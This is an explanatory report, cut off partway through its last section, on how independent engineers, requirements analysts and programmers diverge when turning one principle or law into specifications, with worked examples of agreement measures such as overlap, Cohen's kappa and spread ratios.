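# How Much Independent Engineers Disagree When They Turn the Same Principle into Specifications

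## How a specification is derived and how disagreement is measured

A safety principle states a general aim, for example that a plant must not release toxic gas, a treatment must not harm the patient, or a vehicle must not endanger pedestrians. Nobody can inspect a product against a statement that general, so someone first has to work out a derived specification, which is a checkable list of requirements, hazards (conditions or events that can lead to harm), ratings or criteria. Designers, testers and regulators then work mostly from that list. Chemical engineers, hospital staff, carmakers and programmers all do this work under different names, as do AI developers when they write down what counts as a good answer from a model.

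Usually one team derives the specification once, so a reader can't tell how much of it follows from the principle and how much depends on who was on the team. One way to check is to have several teams work separately from the same principle and compare what they produce, but this takes a lot of time and staff. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, considered an independent second analysis for every car and judged it impractical, given the industry's deadlines and staffing.

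### From principle to specification

To turn the principle that a vehicle must not endanger pedestrians into a specification, an analyst must first settle its scope. Khastgir and colleagues used the example of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km per hour and no steering wheel or pedals. For this pod, the analyst must decide whether "pedestrian" covers a child on a scooter or a passenger who got out two seconds ago, and whether "the vehicle" includes a software update installed next year.

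Regulators argue about this too. In May 2026, experts working on a United Nations regulation for automated driving considered a proposal from the group Sentient Futures to count animals as "other road users". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the matter to a later session. Britain is drafting ten safety principles, and the government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), leaves out cyber security, seat belts and the moment when a car hands control back to a human, on the grounds that other parts of the law will cover them. That may well be right, but an analyst would have to draw a wider boundary than the government's to list a collision during a handover as a hazard.

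The analyst then lists hazardous events. Independent safety experts had identified the hazard of the pod colliding with an obstacle after it stops or accelerates into a vulnerable position. Khastgir and colleagues took two events under that heading: the pod travels into a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod brakes when it should not. Someone who started from the pedestrian instead of the pod's motion might list a child behind a parked van, a person in dark clothing whom the sensors miss, and a door that swings open over the pavement. The events an analyst thinks of depend on how the analyst pictures the system. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) makes this point about STPA, a method in which the analyst first draws the system's control loops and then asks how each control action could become unsafe. The drawing varies with the analyst's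 perspective, and the rest of the analysis depends on it.

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, an analyst then rates each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (how often the driving situation arises, E0 to E4), and controllability (how easily the people involved could still avoid the harm, C0 to C3, where C3 is the hardest). A table converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A up to D, or into "QM", below A, for events that need only ordinary quality management. If no class is zero, the table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

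Suppose one analyst rates "pod travels into pedestrian" as S3, E4, C3, which gives level D. A colleague thinks that most people survive a crash at 25 km per hour and that nine in ten would get out of the way, and so rates it S2, E4, C2, which gives level B. Neither has made a mistake, but the ratings lead to different amounts of work because the standard highly recommends fault injection tests of the software at level D and only recommends them at B. Khastgir and colleagues point out that lower levels are cheaper to develop for, which gives the industry a constant reason to prefer them.

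A test engineer cannot tell from a rating alone what to measure, so somebody has to set a threshold. That threshold can change even when the aim does not. A United Nations regulation on automatic emergency braking originally permitted a higher impact speed against a pedestrian than against a car, but a later series of amendments lowered the pedestrian limit to match the one for cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*. The American rule of 2024 instead sets a speed up to which the brakes must activate automatically when the system detects a pedestrian. SEMA News, a trade publication, gives that speed as 45 miles per hour.

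The choice is wider for driving as a whole. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, consulted on three standards: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to set. When the previous government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The current draft keeps that standard and adds no numerical target, because small trials could not provide enough data to show whether a vehicle had met one.

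The phrase "careful and competent driver" is open to interpretation. *Automated vehicles* describes how the Dutch vehicle authority, in considering how to assess lane-keeping systems, takes it to mean a driver who could enter the training programme for driving examiners. Two British agencies started instead from the assessment framework that examiners already use. Official bodies in two countries have therefore begun to build different tests from the same phrase.

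Finally, the requirements conflict. Hard braking protects the person in front of the pod but may injure a standing passenger, and "pod does unintended braking" is already listed as a hazardous event. Under the sixth British principle, a vehicle should minimise risk to its occupants and to other road users, without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. The principle doesn't set a priority for cases where the vehicle cannot protect both. One analyst will cap the braking force to protect passengers, another will not, and both can cite the principle to justify their choice.

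### Measures of disagreement

The basic measure for lists is overlap, which is the number of items both analysts found divided by the number of distinct items either found. Suppose one analyst finds 10 pedestrian hazards, another finds 8, and 6 appear on both lists. That makes 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 distinct hazards and an overlap of 6/12, or 50%. Dividing by the length of the shorter list instead gives 6/8, or 75%, and dividing by all 18 entries gives 6/18, or 33%. Since the same two lists can produce all three figures, a percentage is nearly useless unless its denominator is stated.

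Much of the experience with this measure comes from usability research, where evaluators watch people use a website or program and list the problems they encounter. Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, describe two evaluators who found 14 and 17 problems with 10 in common, an overlap of 10/21 or 48%. The average overlap across all six pairs among four evaluators was 41%. Another measure, the share of problems that every evaluator found, gives a much lower figure. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. All four found only 20% of the 93 problems, and 46% were found by only one evaluator. The two measures should not be compared directly, because the share that everyone found can only fall or stay level as more evaluators join, whereas an average over pairs has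 no built-in tendency to fall.

Before anyone can count shared items, someone has to decide which items are the same. For example, "pod fails to see child behind van" could be the same hazard as "pod travels into pedestrian", a special case of it, or a separate hazard. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and then match up the resulting problems, alone and in teams, while 10 experts matched them independently. Agreement was about 40% regardless of who did the matching, but the individuals, teams and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were alike. Similar percentages can therefore come from quite different pairings, and an overlap figure depends partly on who did the matching.

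Ratings are a different matter, because both raters judge the same fixed set of items and some of their agreement will be luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the proportion of items on which the raters agree, and Pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

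Now suppose two raters go through 100 hazards, each calls 90 of them low and 10 high, and they agree on 80.

| | Rater B: low | Rater B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: low | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Rater A: high | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. In an example from Lewis and Sauro, two raters also agree on 80% of items but use "yes" and "no" in a 60/40 split, so chance agreement is only 0.52 and kappa is 0.58.

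Statisticians often treat the first kind of result as a defect of kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) shows a table with 90% agreement and a kappa of −0.05, and recommends another statistic. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem in real data. Three evaluators classifying clinical trials agreed 84% of the time on one feature, but their kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues prefer AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and would give about 0.76 for the table above.

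For safety work, that figure overstates how well the raters agree. Each rated ten hazards high, with no overlap. The purpose of rating is to find the high hazards, and a project that acted on the first rater's ratings would spend its effort on ten that the second thought minor. It is sensible to report agreement separately for each category, as Feinstein and Cicchetti suggested when they described the paradox in 1990. In the invented table, agreement is 89% on "low" and zero on "high".

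Kappa cannot be applied directly to lists that two analysts write from scratch, because it requires a count of the items that both people rejected, as Lewis and Sauro explain. For these lists, that count would be the number of hazards neither analyst thought of. That number is unknown, though statisticians can sometimes estimate it from the overlap between the lists.

When there are more than two raters, missing ratings or an ordered scale, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, it can treat A against D as a larger disagreement than A against B, which simple kappa cannot. But no coefficient can detect a disagreement that the scores don't reflect. If one analyst writes S3, E3, C2 and another writes S2, E4, C2, both arrive at ASIL B, even though they disagree about how badly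 the pod would hurt someone and how often the situation arises.

For quantities such as accident frequencies, the simplest measure is the spread ratio, which is the highest estimate divided by the lowest. If three teams put the yearly chance that a fleet of pods kills a pedestrian at 1 in 100, 1 in 500 and 1 in 20,000, the spread ratio is 200. A single outlying estimate can determine the ratio, and adding more teams can never lower it. Whether the spread matters depends on the safety limit. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the fleet fails on two of the estimates and passes on the third, but with a limit of 1 in 50, it passes on all three.

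### Reliability, validity and what a study holds constant

These numbers all describe reliability, which is whether repeated or independent analyses give the same result, rather than validity, which is whether the result is right. Shankar and Bangdiwala describe reliability as a comparison between raters and validity as a comparison between a rater and a gold standard. Hazard analysis seldom has a gold standard, because the accidents that would supply one are rare and come too late, so researchers measure agreement instead.

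Agreement between teams does not show that they are right. Two teams with the same training may both forget that the pod can roll backwards on a hill, and comparing the teams' lists cannot reveal a hazard that every team missed. Khastgir and colleagues, citing a review of quantitative risk analysis, note that a compulsory method could bring results closer together without making them accurate.

Disagreement supports firmer conclusions, though they depend on what the teams disagree about. If two teams list different hazards, every entry on both lists may be real, in which case at least one list is incomplete. If they give different risk figures for the same accident, at most one can be correct when the figures estimate a frequency in the world. But a risk figure can instead express an assessor's uncertainty, as in Bayesian analysis, and then two teams with different knowledge may properly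 differ. *Reliability and validity of risk analysis* (Aven and Heide, 2009) accordingly defines reliability and validity differently for different kinds of analysis. *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011) tests risk assessments against both criteria and concludes that they do not in general satisfy them.

Aven and Heide also separate three grades of reliability:

- R1: a rerun of the same method gives the same result.
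- R2: different teams get the same result with the same methods and data.
- R3: different teams get the same result from the same scope and objectives, with a free choice of methods and data.

Close agreement among teams given the same method and data is little evidence that teams choosing their own would agree, because the study's organiser has already made many of the choices on which they could have differed. Regulators often deal with teams that choose their own. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new United Nations regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management and safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe) than on pass/fail tests. Each manufacturer will therefore do much of the derivation itself. Even R3 takes the scope as given, so the dispute over insects falls outside all three grades.

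A figure for agreement may measure how similarly people write a specification or how similarly they apply a finished one, and people who accept every word of a specification can still disagree when they apply it. For example, the draft United Nations rules include a clause on unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that in April 2026 Britain proposed new wording for the guidance on what this clause forbids, to make clear that a vehicle may join a motorway or wait at a turn even though others must adjust their speed. In the study by Zec and colleagues, evaluators agreed on only 39% of classifications of a trial's main outcome measure, even though they had ready-made categories.

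Rating involves both activities, because an analyst who assigns an ASIL applies the scale in ISO 26262 and also writes part of the pod's specification. The remedies for disagreement differ as well. Better wording or a guidance note can narrow disagreement among people who apply a text, but it cannot add a hazard that the writers never listed.

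## Requirements that different analysts drew from the same customer

Many software specifications start with an analyst interviewing someone who knows the problem, such as the manager of a recycling plant, and then writing down what the system must do. Software engineers call this requirements elicitation, a name that suggests the requirements already exist in the customer's head. If they do, two competent analysts who interview the same customer should write much the same document. Researchers in Madrid and the US state of Georgia have tested this by sending dozens of analysts to the same few customers.

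### The Madrid interviews

In *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (2024), Aranda, Dieste and Juristo analysed interviews that the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid organised between 2007 and 2015. Most of the analysts were master's students, and one group came from a conference. A control system for a battery recycling plant, a subject new to most of them, was specified by 88 analysts, and 36 specified an instant messaging program, which is familiar to everyone. Some analysts did both.

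The researchers first wrote a full checklist for each problem. The recycling list had 51 elements: 24 concepts (such as "vat"), 12 processes (such as "separate batteries") and 15 requirements, which state what the system must do. The messaging list had 54. Three people took turns as the customer, after studying the checklist so that their answers would match. An analyst usually had 30 minutes to ask anything and 90 minutes to write a report in any format, and a researcher then ticked off the elements it contained. The researchers therefore kept the problem, the customer's knowledge and, mostly, the time the same, but let each analyst decide what to ask and how to write the report.

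The average recycling report contained 42% of the elements and the average messaging report 35%. Individual reports varied widely. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (Aranda, Dieste and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same interviews, gives a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points for recycling analysts with a computing background. An analyst one standard deviation above the mean found about 59% of the elements, and an analyst one standard deviation below it found about 26%.

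Coverage alone doesn't show how far two reports agree, because two analysts who each find 40% may have found the same 40% or, between them, 80%. The published counts for each element are enough to work it out. If 85 analysts mention batteries, then 85 × 84 / 2 = 3,570 of the 3,828 possible pairs share that element. Adding up such pairs over all 51 elements and dividing by 3,828 gives an average of 12.5 shared elements. The average report contained 21.1 elements, so two reports together contained 2 × 21.1 − 12.5 = 29.7 distinct ones, which makes an overlap of 42%. The same sum for messaging gives 35%. (That these match the coverage figures is a coincidence.)

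For the 15 recycling requirements alone, the overlap was much lower. The average analyst wrote 4.5 of them, and an average pair shared 1.6 of the 7.4 that at least one of them wrote, or 22%. The analysts agreed more about what was in the plant than about what the control system should do, which is the part a programmer would build from. The 22% may overstate their agreement, since it excludes requirements that analysts wrote outside the checklist, and these would mostly lower the overlap.

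### What almost everyone found and almost no one found

The counts for individual elements run from nearly all of the analysts to a single one.

| Element of the recycling problem | Analysts out of 88 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 85 | 97% |
| Machine | 84 | 95% |
| Separate the batteries | 81 | 92% |
| Shut down the separator when an output bin reaches a set quantity | 42 | 48% |
| Shut down the distiller when an output bin reaches a set quantity | 28 | 32% |
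| Cadmium | 15 | 17% |
| Mercury | 7 | 8% |
| Record which recycling batch the ash in each waste vat came from | 7 | 8% |
| Shut down the distiller when the distillation time has expired | 1 | 1% |

Each of the 15 recycling requirements appeared in fewer than half of the reports. In the messaging problem, all 36 analysts mentioned messages and 34 mentioned sending them, but only six wrote that the program should tell users when their ID or password is wrong, and only one wrote that it should run in both the foreground and the background.

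The elements that analysts included most often were next to each other in the researchers' diagrams. In the recycling plant, they clustered around the batteries and the machines that separate, crush and distil them, while most analysts left out the ash, the waste vats and the incinerator. Aranda and colleagues hypothesize that analysts begin with the most important element and work outwards along its connections, seldom jumping to a distant part of the problem, but they did not test this.

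The items that analysts left out would worry a safety engineer, even though nobody designed the checklist around safety. Mercury and cadmium are toxic, and somebody has to handle the waste. A hazard analysis might depend on the distiller's time limit, which only one of the 88 analysts wrote down. A plant that hired ten of them at random would have had an 11% chance of hiring that analyst.

### What the analysts heard and what they wrote

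Only part of the loss occurred because the analysts forgot to ask. Two of the recycling groups, 37 people in all, questioned the customer together for an hour, so everyone in the room heard the same answers, and then wrote separate reports. Even so, only some of the 21 people in the conference group mentioned that the plant handles batteries in batches.

In 2016 the Madrid researchers replaced the interview with a recording of just under seven minutes that described the whole problem. They gave 24 students 20 minutes to play, pause and rewind it. The students wrote a report and then answered a questionnaire about the same material. On the messaging problem, the reports contained 35% of the elements, no more than after an interview, but the questionnaire answers covered 71%. On the recycling problem, the figures were 56% and 67%.

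Aranda and colleagues conclude that analysts lose much of what they know when they write it up. The messaging figures support this, although they come from ten students who wrote very short reports, and a questionnaire prompts recall more than a blank page does. The recycling figures support it less clearly. Coverage in the reports was 14 points higher when a complete recording replaced the interview, and the questionnaire added another 11. If the groups were comparable, about as much was lost in the interview as in the write-up.

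More interviewing didn't help much. In 2013 the analysts could return for a second interview, but their coverage of the recycling problem didn't change, and their coverage of the messaging problem changed by 3 to 5 points.

Changing the customer made a larger difference. In one class in 2012, seven students interviewed Oscar Dieste about recycling, in English, and covered 25% of the elements on average. Seven classmates interviewed another researcher, in his native Spanish, and covered 51%. Both customers had studied the same checklist. Analysts tended to favour the same elements whoever they spoke to, but the number they found depended on the customer, although Aranda and colleagues describe the differences between customers on this problem as slight. All 12 analysts who interviewed the other researcher about recycling mentioned the battery supplier, against 40% of the 68 who interviewed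 Dieste. Some of the apparent disagreement between analysts therefore comes from how fluently or fully the customer talked, and this also affects the 42% overlap figure.

### Experience, familiarity and the use of students

To see whether experienced analysts miss less, Aranda and colleagues asked the participants how many years of each kind of experience they had. They adjusted the scores for differences in the customer, the interview format and recent training, then used regression to estimate how many percentage points coverage changed with each additional year.

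| Type of experience | Recycling (unfamiliar), 69 analysts | Messaging (familiar), 29 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | +0.5 points a year | +4.4 points a year |
| Requirements work | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Software development | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Professional work in general | −0.5 | −2.6 |

In the recycling problem, the four kinds of experience together explained 2% of the variation between analysts. At half a point a year, an analyst would need decades of interviewing to gain what the students of 2012 gained from a more talkative customer. Experience may matter more in a familiar domain, but the evidence is weak. In the messaging problem, the effects of interviewing and of general professional work had p-values of about 0.08, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the model as a whole was not significant. The figure of 4.4 points also depends on very few people, since 24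 of the 31 messaging analysts who reported their interviewing experience had a year or less and only one had five years or more.

Familiarity alone did not raise coverage. The analysts found a smaller share of the familiar messaging problem than of the unfamiliar recycling problem. Aranda and colleagues suspect this was because the messaging process was more complicated. In an earlier experiment that balanced the complexity of the two domains, they found that analysts did better with the familiar one.

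Experience also made little difference to which elements the analysts found. In the recycling problem, novices and people with five or more years of requirements work tended to find and miss the same elements. Adding a senior analyst to a team would probably have produced another mention of the separator but still no time limit on the distiller.

Aranda and colleagues do see one benefit: experience seems to protect analysts from doing very badly, because the lowest scores rise when coverage is plotted against years of requirements experience. However, they drew the line marking those lowest scores by hand, and the samples contain far fewer veterans than beginners, so a very low score was less likely to appear among the veterans even if experience had no effect.

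The conference group offers a partial test of whether professionals would have found more requirements and agreed better than the students who made up most of the participants. Its 21 members were researchers and practitioners at REFSQ, a conference on requirements engineering, and they covered 37% of the recycling problem. A group of 16 students at the end of a requirements course, who interviewed the same customer in the same format, covered 48%. The comparison favors the students, who had 90 minutes to write instead of an hour and had just spent 16 weeks on the subject. Even so, it seems unlikely that practitioners would have found nearly everything.

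Aranda and colleagues review older studies of working analysts that found similar results. Pitts and Browne tested 54 professionals with an average of 11 years' experience and found almost no correlation (0.075) between years of experience and the number of requirements. Marakas and Elam found that professionals did about 3% better than students, a difference that chance could easily explain. In an experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru, novices who followed a structured interview outperformed experienced analysts who improvised.

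These older results weaken the objection but do not rule it out. They measure how much professionals find, and professionals could find no more than students yet still agree more closely with one another. Only the comparison of hits and misses by experience bears on agreement, and just 17 of the recycling analysts it covers had five or more years of requirements work.

### The summer camp

The Madrid researchers scored reports against a checklist, so they could see what was missing but not what the analysts had made up. *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath, 2022) looked at what analysts added. Debnath played a customer who wanted a system to run a summer camp, and 58 master's students at Kennesaw State University in Georgia each interviewed him. Most of the students also worked as developers or analysts.

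To prepare, Debnath studied about 50 user stories that others had written for such a system. A user story is a one-sentence requirement that names a role, a wish and usually a reason, for example a camp administrator who wants to add campers to keep track of them. Each student interviewed him for 15 minutes, worked on the results for two weeks with notes, diagrams or a prototype, interviewed him for another 15 minutes, and then wrote 50 to 60 user stories. Debnath answered from the original stories when he could and improvised otherwise.

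The researchers picked 30 of the students at random from those who had agreed to publication, and labelled every story by where its content came from. They report 95% confidence intervals for the average analyst:

- 30% to 38% of the stories contained only what was already in the customer's original set.
- 54% to 62% added something new within one of the five subject areas that the customer had in mind, such as personnel or communication.
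- 12% to 20% belonged to subject areas that he had not considered at all.

The middle group, called "refinements", covers any new content in an existing area. Some analysts probably filled in details, but one story in the group asked for a way for employees to swap shifts, which is a new feature. About two thirds of what an average analyst wrote therefore went beyond the customer's original stories. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that analysts and customers create requirements together.

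The analysts also differed in what they emphasized and what they added to those stories. Administrative work for the camp's clients made up 64% of the original stories but only 26% of the average analyst's, with a range from 6% to 55%. Two analysts wrote nothing for camp workers and four wrote nothing for parents. All 30 introduced at least one new subject area, and together they introduced 20. The most common was security and privacy, which the original stories did not mention. Sixteen analysts added requirements for it, while the other 14 wrote none, although the system would hold children's records.

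The exact percentages are uncertain. Analysts who ran out of material may have invented stories to reach 50, and some of the "new" content may have come from Debnath's improvised answers. He also helped label the stories, although the researchers worked independently on samples of the labels and discussed their disagreements. These problems are less likely to explain the wide spread between analysts, since they all had the same customer and the same quota.

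### Omissions, inventions and levels of detail

Neither group of researchers measured both what analysts left out and what they invented. In Madrid, the customers could have supplied every element, so any missing element was an omission, but nobody counted inventions. Ferrari and colleagues measured how much of each analyst's list came from the customer, but not how much of the customer's list the analyst kept. The average analyst wrote perhaps 19 stories that trace back fully to the original 50 or so. One of these stories can cover several of the original ones, so the number of original stories that were lost is unknown.

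An omission is the most worrying difference for a safety requirement because nobody who works on the system later has a reason to look for what is missing. If the requirements omit the timer, the designer leaves it out and the tester writes no test for it. The most promising remedy in these studies is to ask more specific questions. In another experiment by Pitts and Browne, which Aranda and colleagues summarise, 54 practising analysts gathered more requirements, and more complete ones, when they had prompts designed to get around common lapses in thinking. The structured interview that helped Agarwal and Tanniru's novices came from a model of the kind of decision they were studying. Whoever writes the prompts has a lot of influence, since a topic missing from the prompts may be missing from every analyst's list.

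Looking at existing products also helps, up to a point. Ferrari and colleagues had their students try at least five related apps and write 20 more user stories. Between 28% and 42% of these stories covered subjects new to the student who wrote them, and other students had already thought of many of these subjects during the interviews. But security and privacy received less attention in this round than before, and the most common new topic was maps and directions. People who browse apps notice the features on the screen and can easily overlook safeguards that work in the background.

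Requirements that analysts invent need a different check. A security requirement that the customer never requested may be the most valuable one in the document. But 16 of the 30 analysts made the campers users of the system, which the original idea did not include, and Ferrari and colleagues point out that many campers would be too young to own a phone. One analyst wanted campers to have usernames so that other people could tag them in real time, which introduces a new risk to the children's safety. The usual protection is to take the finished list back to the customer and the people the system will affect, but the experiment did not include this step.

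Differences in detail are harder to recognise, and some of the Madrid omissions may be differences of this kind. For four of the plant's five machines, the checklist had the same kind of rule, which required an automatic shut-down when the output reached a set quantity. Yet 42 analysts reported it for the separator, 39 for the shredder, 34 for the crusher and 28 for the distiller. An analyst who described it for one machine may have meant it for all four. The researchers interpreted the reports instead of looking for exact wording, and Aranda and colleagues acknowledge that a single person scored each experiment. A stricter or more generous scorer would have obtained different counts.

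A developer of an office program can often fill a gap in a requirement with a sensible guess, but in a safety requirement the missing detail may be essential. "The distiller shall shut down automatically" matches what the customer wanted but doesn't specify whether the quantity in the bin or the time should trigger the shut-down. A programmer who chooses the bin could build a distiller that keeps running as long as the bin stays nearly empty.

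## Programmers who turned the same law into code

A programmer who starts from a law can read the whole text, whereas an analyst who interviews a customer can miss a requirement the customer never mentions. A speed limit also looks like one of the simplest laws to automate, since a car is either above the posted number or it isn't. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this by asking 52 programmers to write software that issues speeding tickets.

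### The speed limit experiment

Hartzog taught law in Alabama, and the other three worked at West Point, the US military academy. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), they gave the task to third-year computer science students at West Point. Each student received the speeds a Toyota Prius's on-board computer had recorded on a real commute, and a second file of speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand. The students had two weeks and worked independently.

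The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They wrote a detailed specification for other students, which a computer scientist and an attorney checked for accuracy. They also briefed students on it aloud.

The commute lasted about an hour. *Strict-ish liability?*, on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The spread ratio has no finite value because the lowest figure is zero. Some students, especially in the "letter of the law" group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Ars Technica notes that most officers ignore the first 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit.

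The full range overstates how much people disagree when they have the same instructions, because it includes students who had different ones. Some of the range may also come from programming errors, since a faulty program can issue no tickets just as a lenient one can. The students also had no legal training, and a traffic lawyer would have known more about how courts treat a long stretch of speeding. But Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that Shay and colleagues attribute the variation to the assumptions and legal interpretations the students had to make. A few such assumptions are enough to produce a range this wide.

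### Twelve seconds of driving

Suppose a car records its speed once a second on a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour, and these are twelve readings in a row:

54, 56, 57, 58, 56, 55, 54, 56, 62, 67, 63, 54

One programmer issues a ticket for every reading above the 55 mph limit. There are eight, so the driver gets eight tickets. Another programmer allows 5 mph of tolerance, as an officer might, and treats consecutive readings as one offence. Only 62, 67 and 63 are above 60, and they are consecutive, so the driver gets one ticket. Both programmers can defend their results, since all eight readings exceed the posted limit but the driver arguably sped up only once.

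The two programmers differ on two separate choices, and other combinations are just as easy to defend:

| Tolerance above the limit | Tickets if each reading is an offence | Tickets if each unbroken stretch is an offence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| 2 mph, for sensor error | 4 | 2 |
| 5 mph | 3 | 1 |
| 10 mph | 1 | 1 |

The row for sensor error has a different justification from the two below it. If the sensor can be wrong by 2 miles per hour, a reading of 56 doesn't prove that the car was speeding. With a tolerance of 5 or 10, drivers who were certainly speeding also avoid a ticket. Practical Ethics reports that, during the commute, the car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to exactly that speed. A strict program would therefore have ticketed a driver who was trying to obey, which is another reason for some tolerance.

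When each reading counts as an offence, the number of tickets depends on the equipment as well as the driving. A sensor that took ten readings a second would raise the first program's total from 8 to about 80, while the second program would still issue one ticket. At one reading a second, a driver who spent 20 minutes above the limit would get 1,200 tickets from the first program. Shay and colleagues point out that an officer with a speed gun cannot watch a car continuously, so legislators had little reason to say where one offence ends and the next begins.

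Even "unbroken stretch" needs a definition. In the example, the car drops to 55 and then 54 for two seconds between its two bursts of speed. A programmer who thinks a driver hovering around the limit commits a single offence would join the two stretches and issue one ticket with no tolerance. The students also had to decide whether speeding for longer should count as a more serious offence.

### Coders who encoded the same copyright law

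Researchers in Australia made a similar comparison using a longer statute, the Copyright Act 1968, and coders who knew some law. Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley ran the first experiment in late 2020. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi, 2025) reports a second experiment on nearly the same sections and compares the results.

In both experiments, the coders first defined terms, such as "person owns copyright", and then combined them into rules. Each rule states that, under certain conditions, an act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, or something belongs to a legal category. One rule might forbid anyone except the owner to reproduce a literary work, and another might permit fair dealing with it for research. The coder then has to add a line stating that the second rule overrides the first. Without that line, the program reaches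 no conclusion about a student who photocopies a chapter for research.

Witt and colleagues used three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together. In the first week, the assistants separately encoded four exceptions to copyright, for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting to agree on a list of key terms, then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. They had up to seven and a half hours of coding time each week.

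Bhuiyan and colleagues recruited eight law students in Dhaka and split them into two groups of four. They trained the students in a fixed method for breaking each sentence of the statute into parts, such as subject, predicate and object, and building the names of terms from those parts. The two groups first encoded the sections on coverage and infringement while the researchers monitored them, and then encoded the exceptions on their own.

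Both teams measured similarity twice, first on the coders' exact wording and then after correcting for differences in form. Witt and colleagues standardized spelling, tense and structure, while Bhuiyan and colleagues matched items by meaning.

| Coders | Terms, exact wording | Terms, after correction | Rules, exact wording | Rules, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three research assistants, working alone | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
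| The same three, after agreeing on terms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| Two trained student groups, unmonitored | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| The same two groups, monitored | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

Similarity between the research assistants is the number of items they share divided by the average length of their two lists, which gives a higher figure than overlap. If two coders each define 50 terms and share 20, their similarity is 40%, but their overlap is 25% because the lists contain 80 distinct terms. By the same conversion, the 85% similarity for terms after the meeting corresponds to an overlap of about 74%, and the 39% for rules to about 24%.

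The jump from 4% to 40% came from clean-up alone, so much of the first week's disagreement over terms was about how to write them down. Some of the remaining disagreement over rules may be harmless too. A coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or two, and the program will give the same answers. For a section on commercial rental, one research assistant wrote a single rule that excluded computer programs, and another wrote three rules to the same effect.

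Other differences would change what a program does. The section on research or study lists matters that "shall" be considered in deciding whether a use is fair, and Australian courts read "shall" as imposing a duty. One of the three research assistants left out the duty and encoded the matters as plain facts. Another combined "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. If all three had agreed on the combined term at their meeting, their encodings would have become more similar but moved further from the case law.

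The meeting clearly helped the coders agree on terms, but this was partly built into the experiment, because they left with a shared list of terms. The change in the rules is better evidence, since the coders wrote those separately. The similarity of their rules rose from 17% to 39% after correction, so three colleagues who had agreed on their vocabulary still wrote mostly different rules.

The Dhaka students agreed with one another much more when Bhuiyan and colleagues monitored them, but the same researchers had trained and monitored both groups and may have steered them towards the same reading. Once the monitoring stopped, similarity on rules fell from 97% to 38%, about the same as the research assistants' level after their meeting. The researchers noticed that some students overlooked or misunderstood parts of the text, and added that none was a native English speaker.

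In both experiments, the coders had help with the sections on coverage and infringement but not with the exceptions, so the effect of the help can't be separated from the difficulty of the sections. The exceptions may well be harder, because they depend on what counts as "fair". Practice is a less likely explanation, since the research assistants had help in the second stage and the students in the first. One experiment had only three coders and the other only two groups, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

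### Fifteen programs that gave bankruptcy advice

Similar encodings can still be wrong. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) could check correctness in *Code-ifying the Law* because they chose a statute for which some of the correct answers are settled. They asked 15 teams to each write a program that takes a person's circumstances and advises whether part of the US Bankruptcy Code applies. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Each team had up to five hours and could search the internet.

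The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including child support, debts from fraud, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt must be assessed separately, so someone who owes both medical bills and child support can have the bills cancelled but must still pay the support. The researchers therefore tested each program on invented debtors with several kinds of debt.

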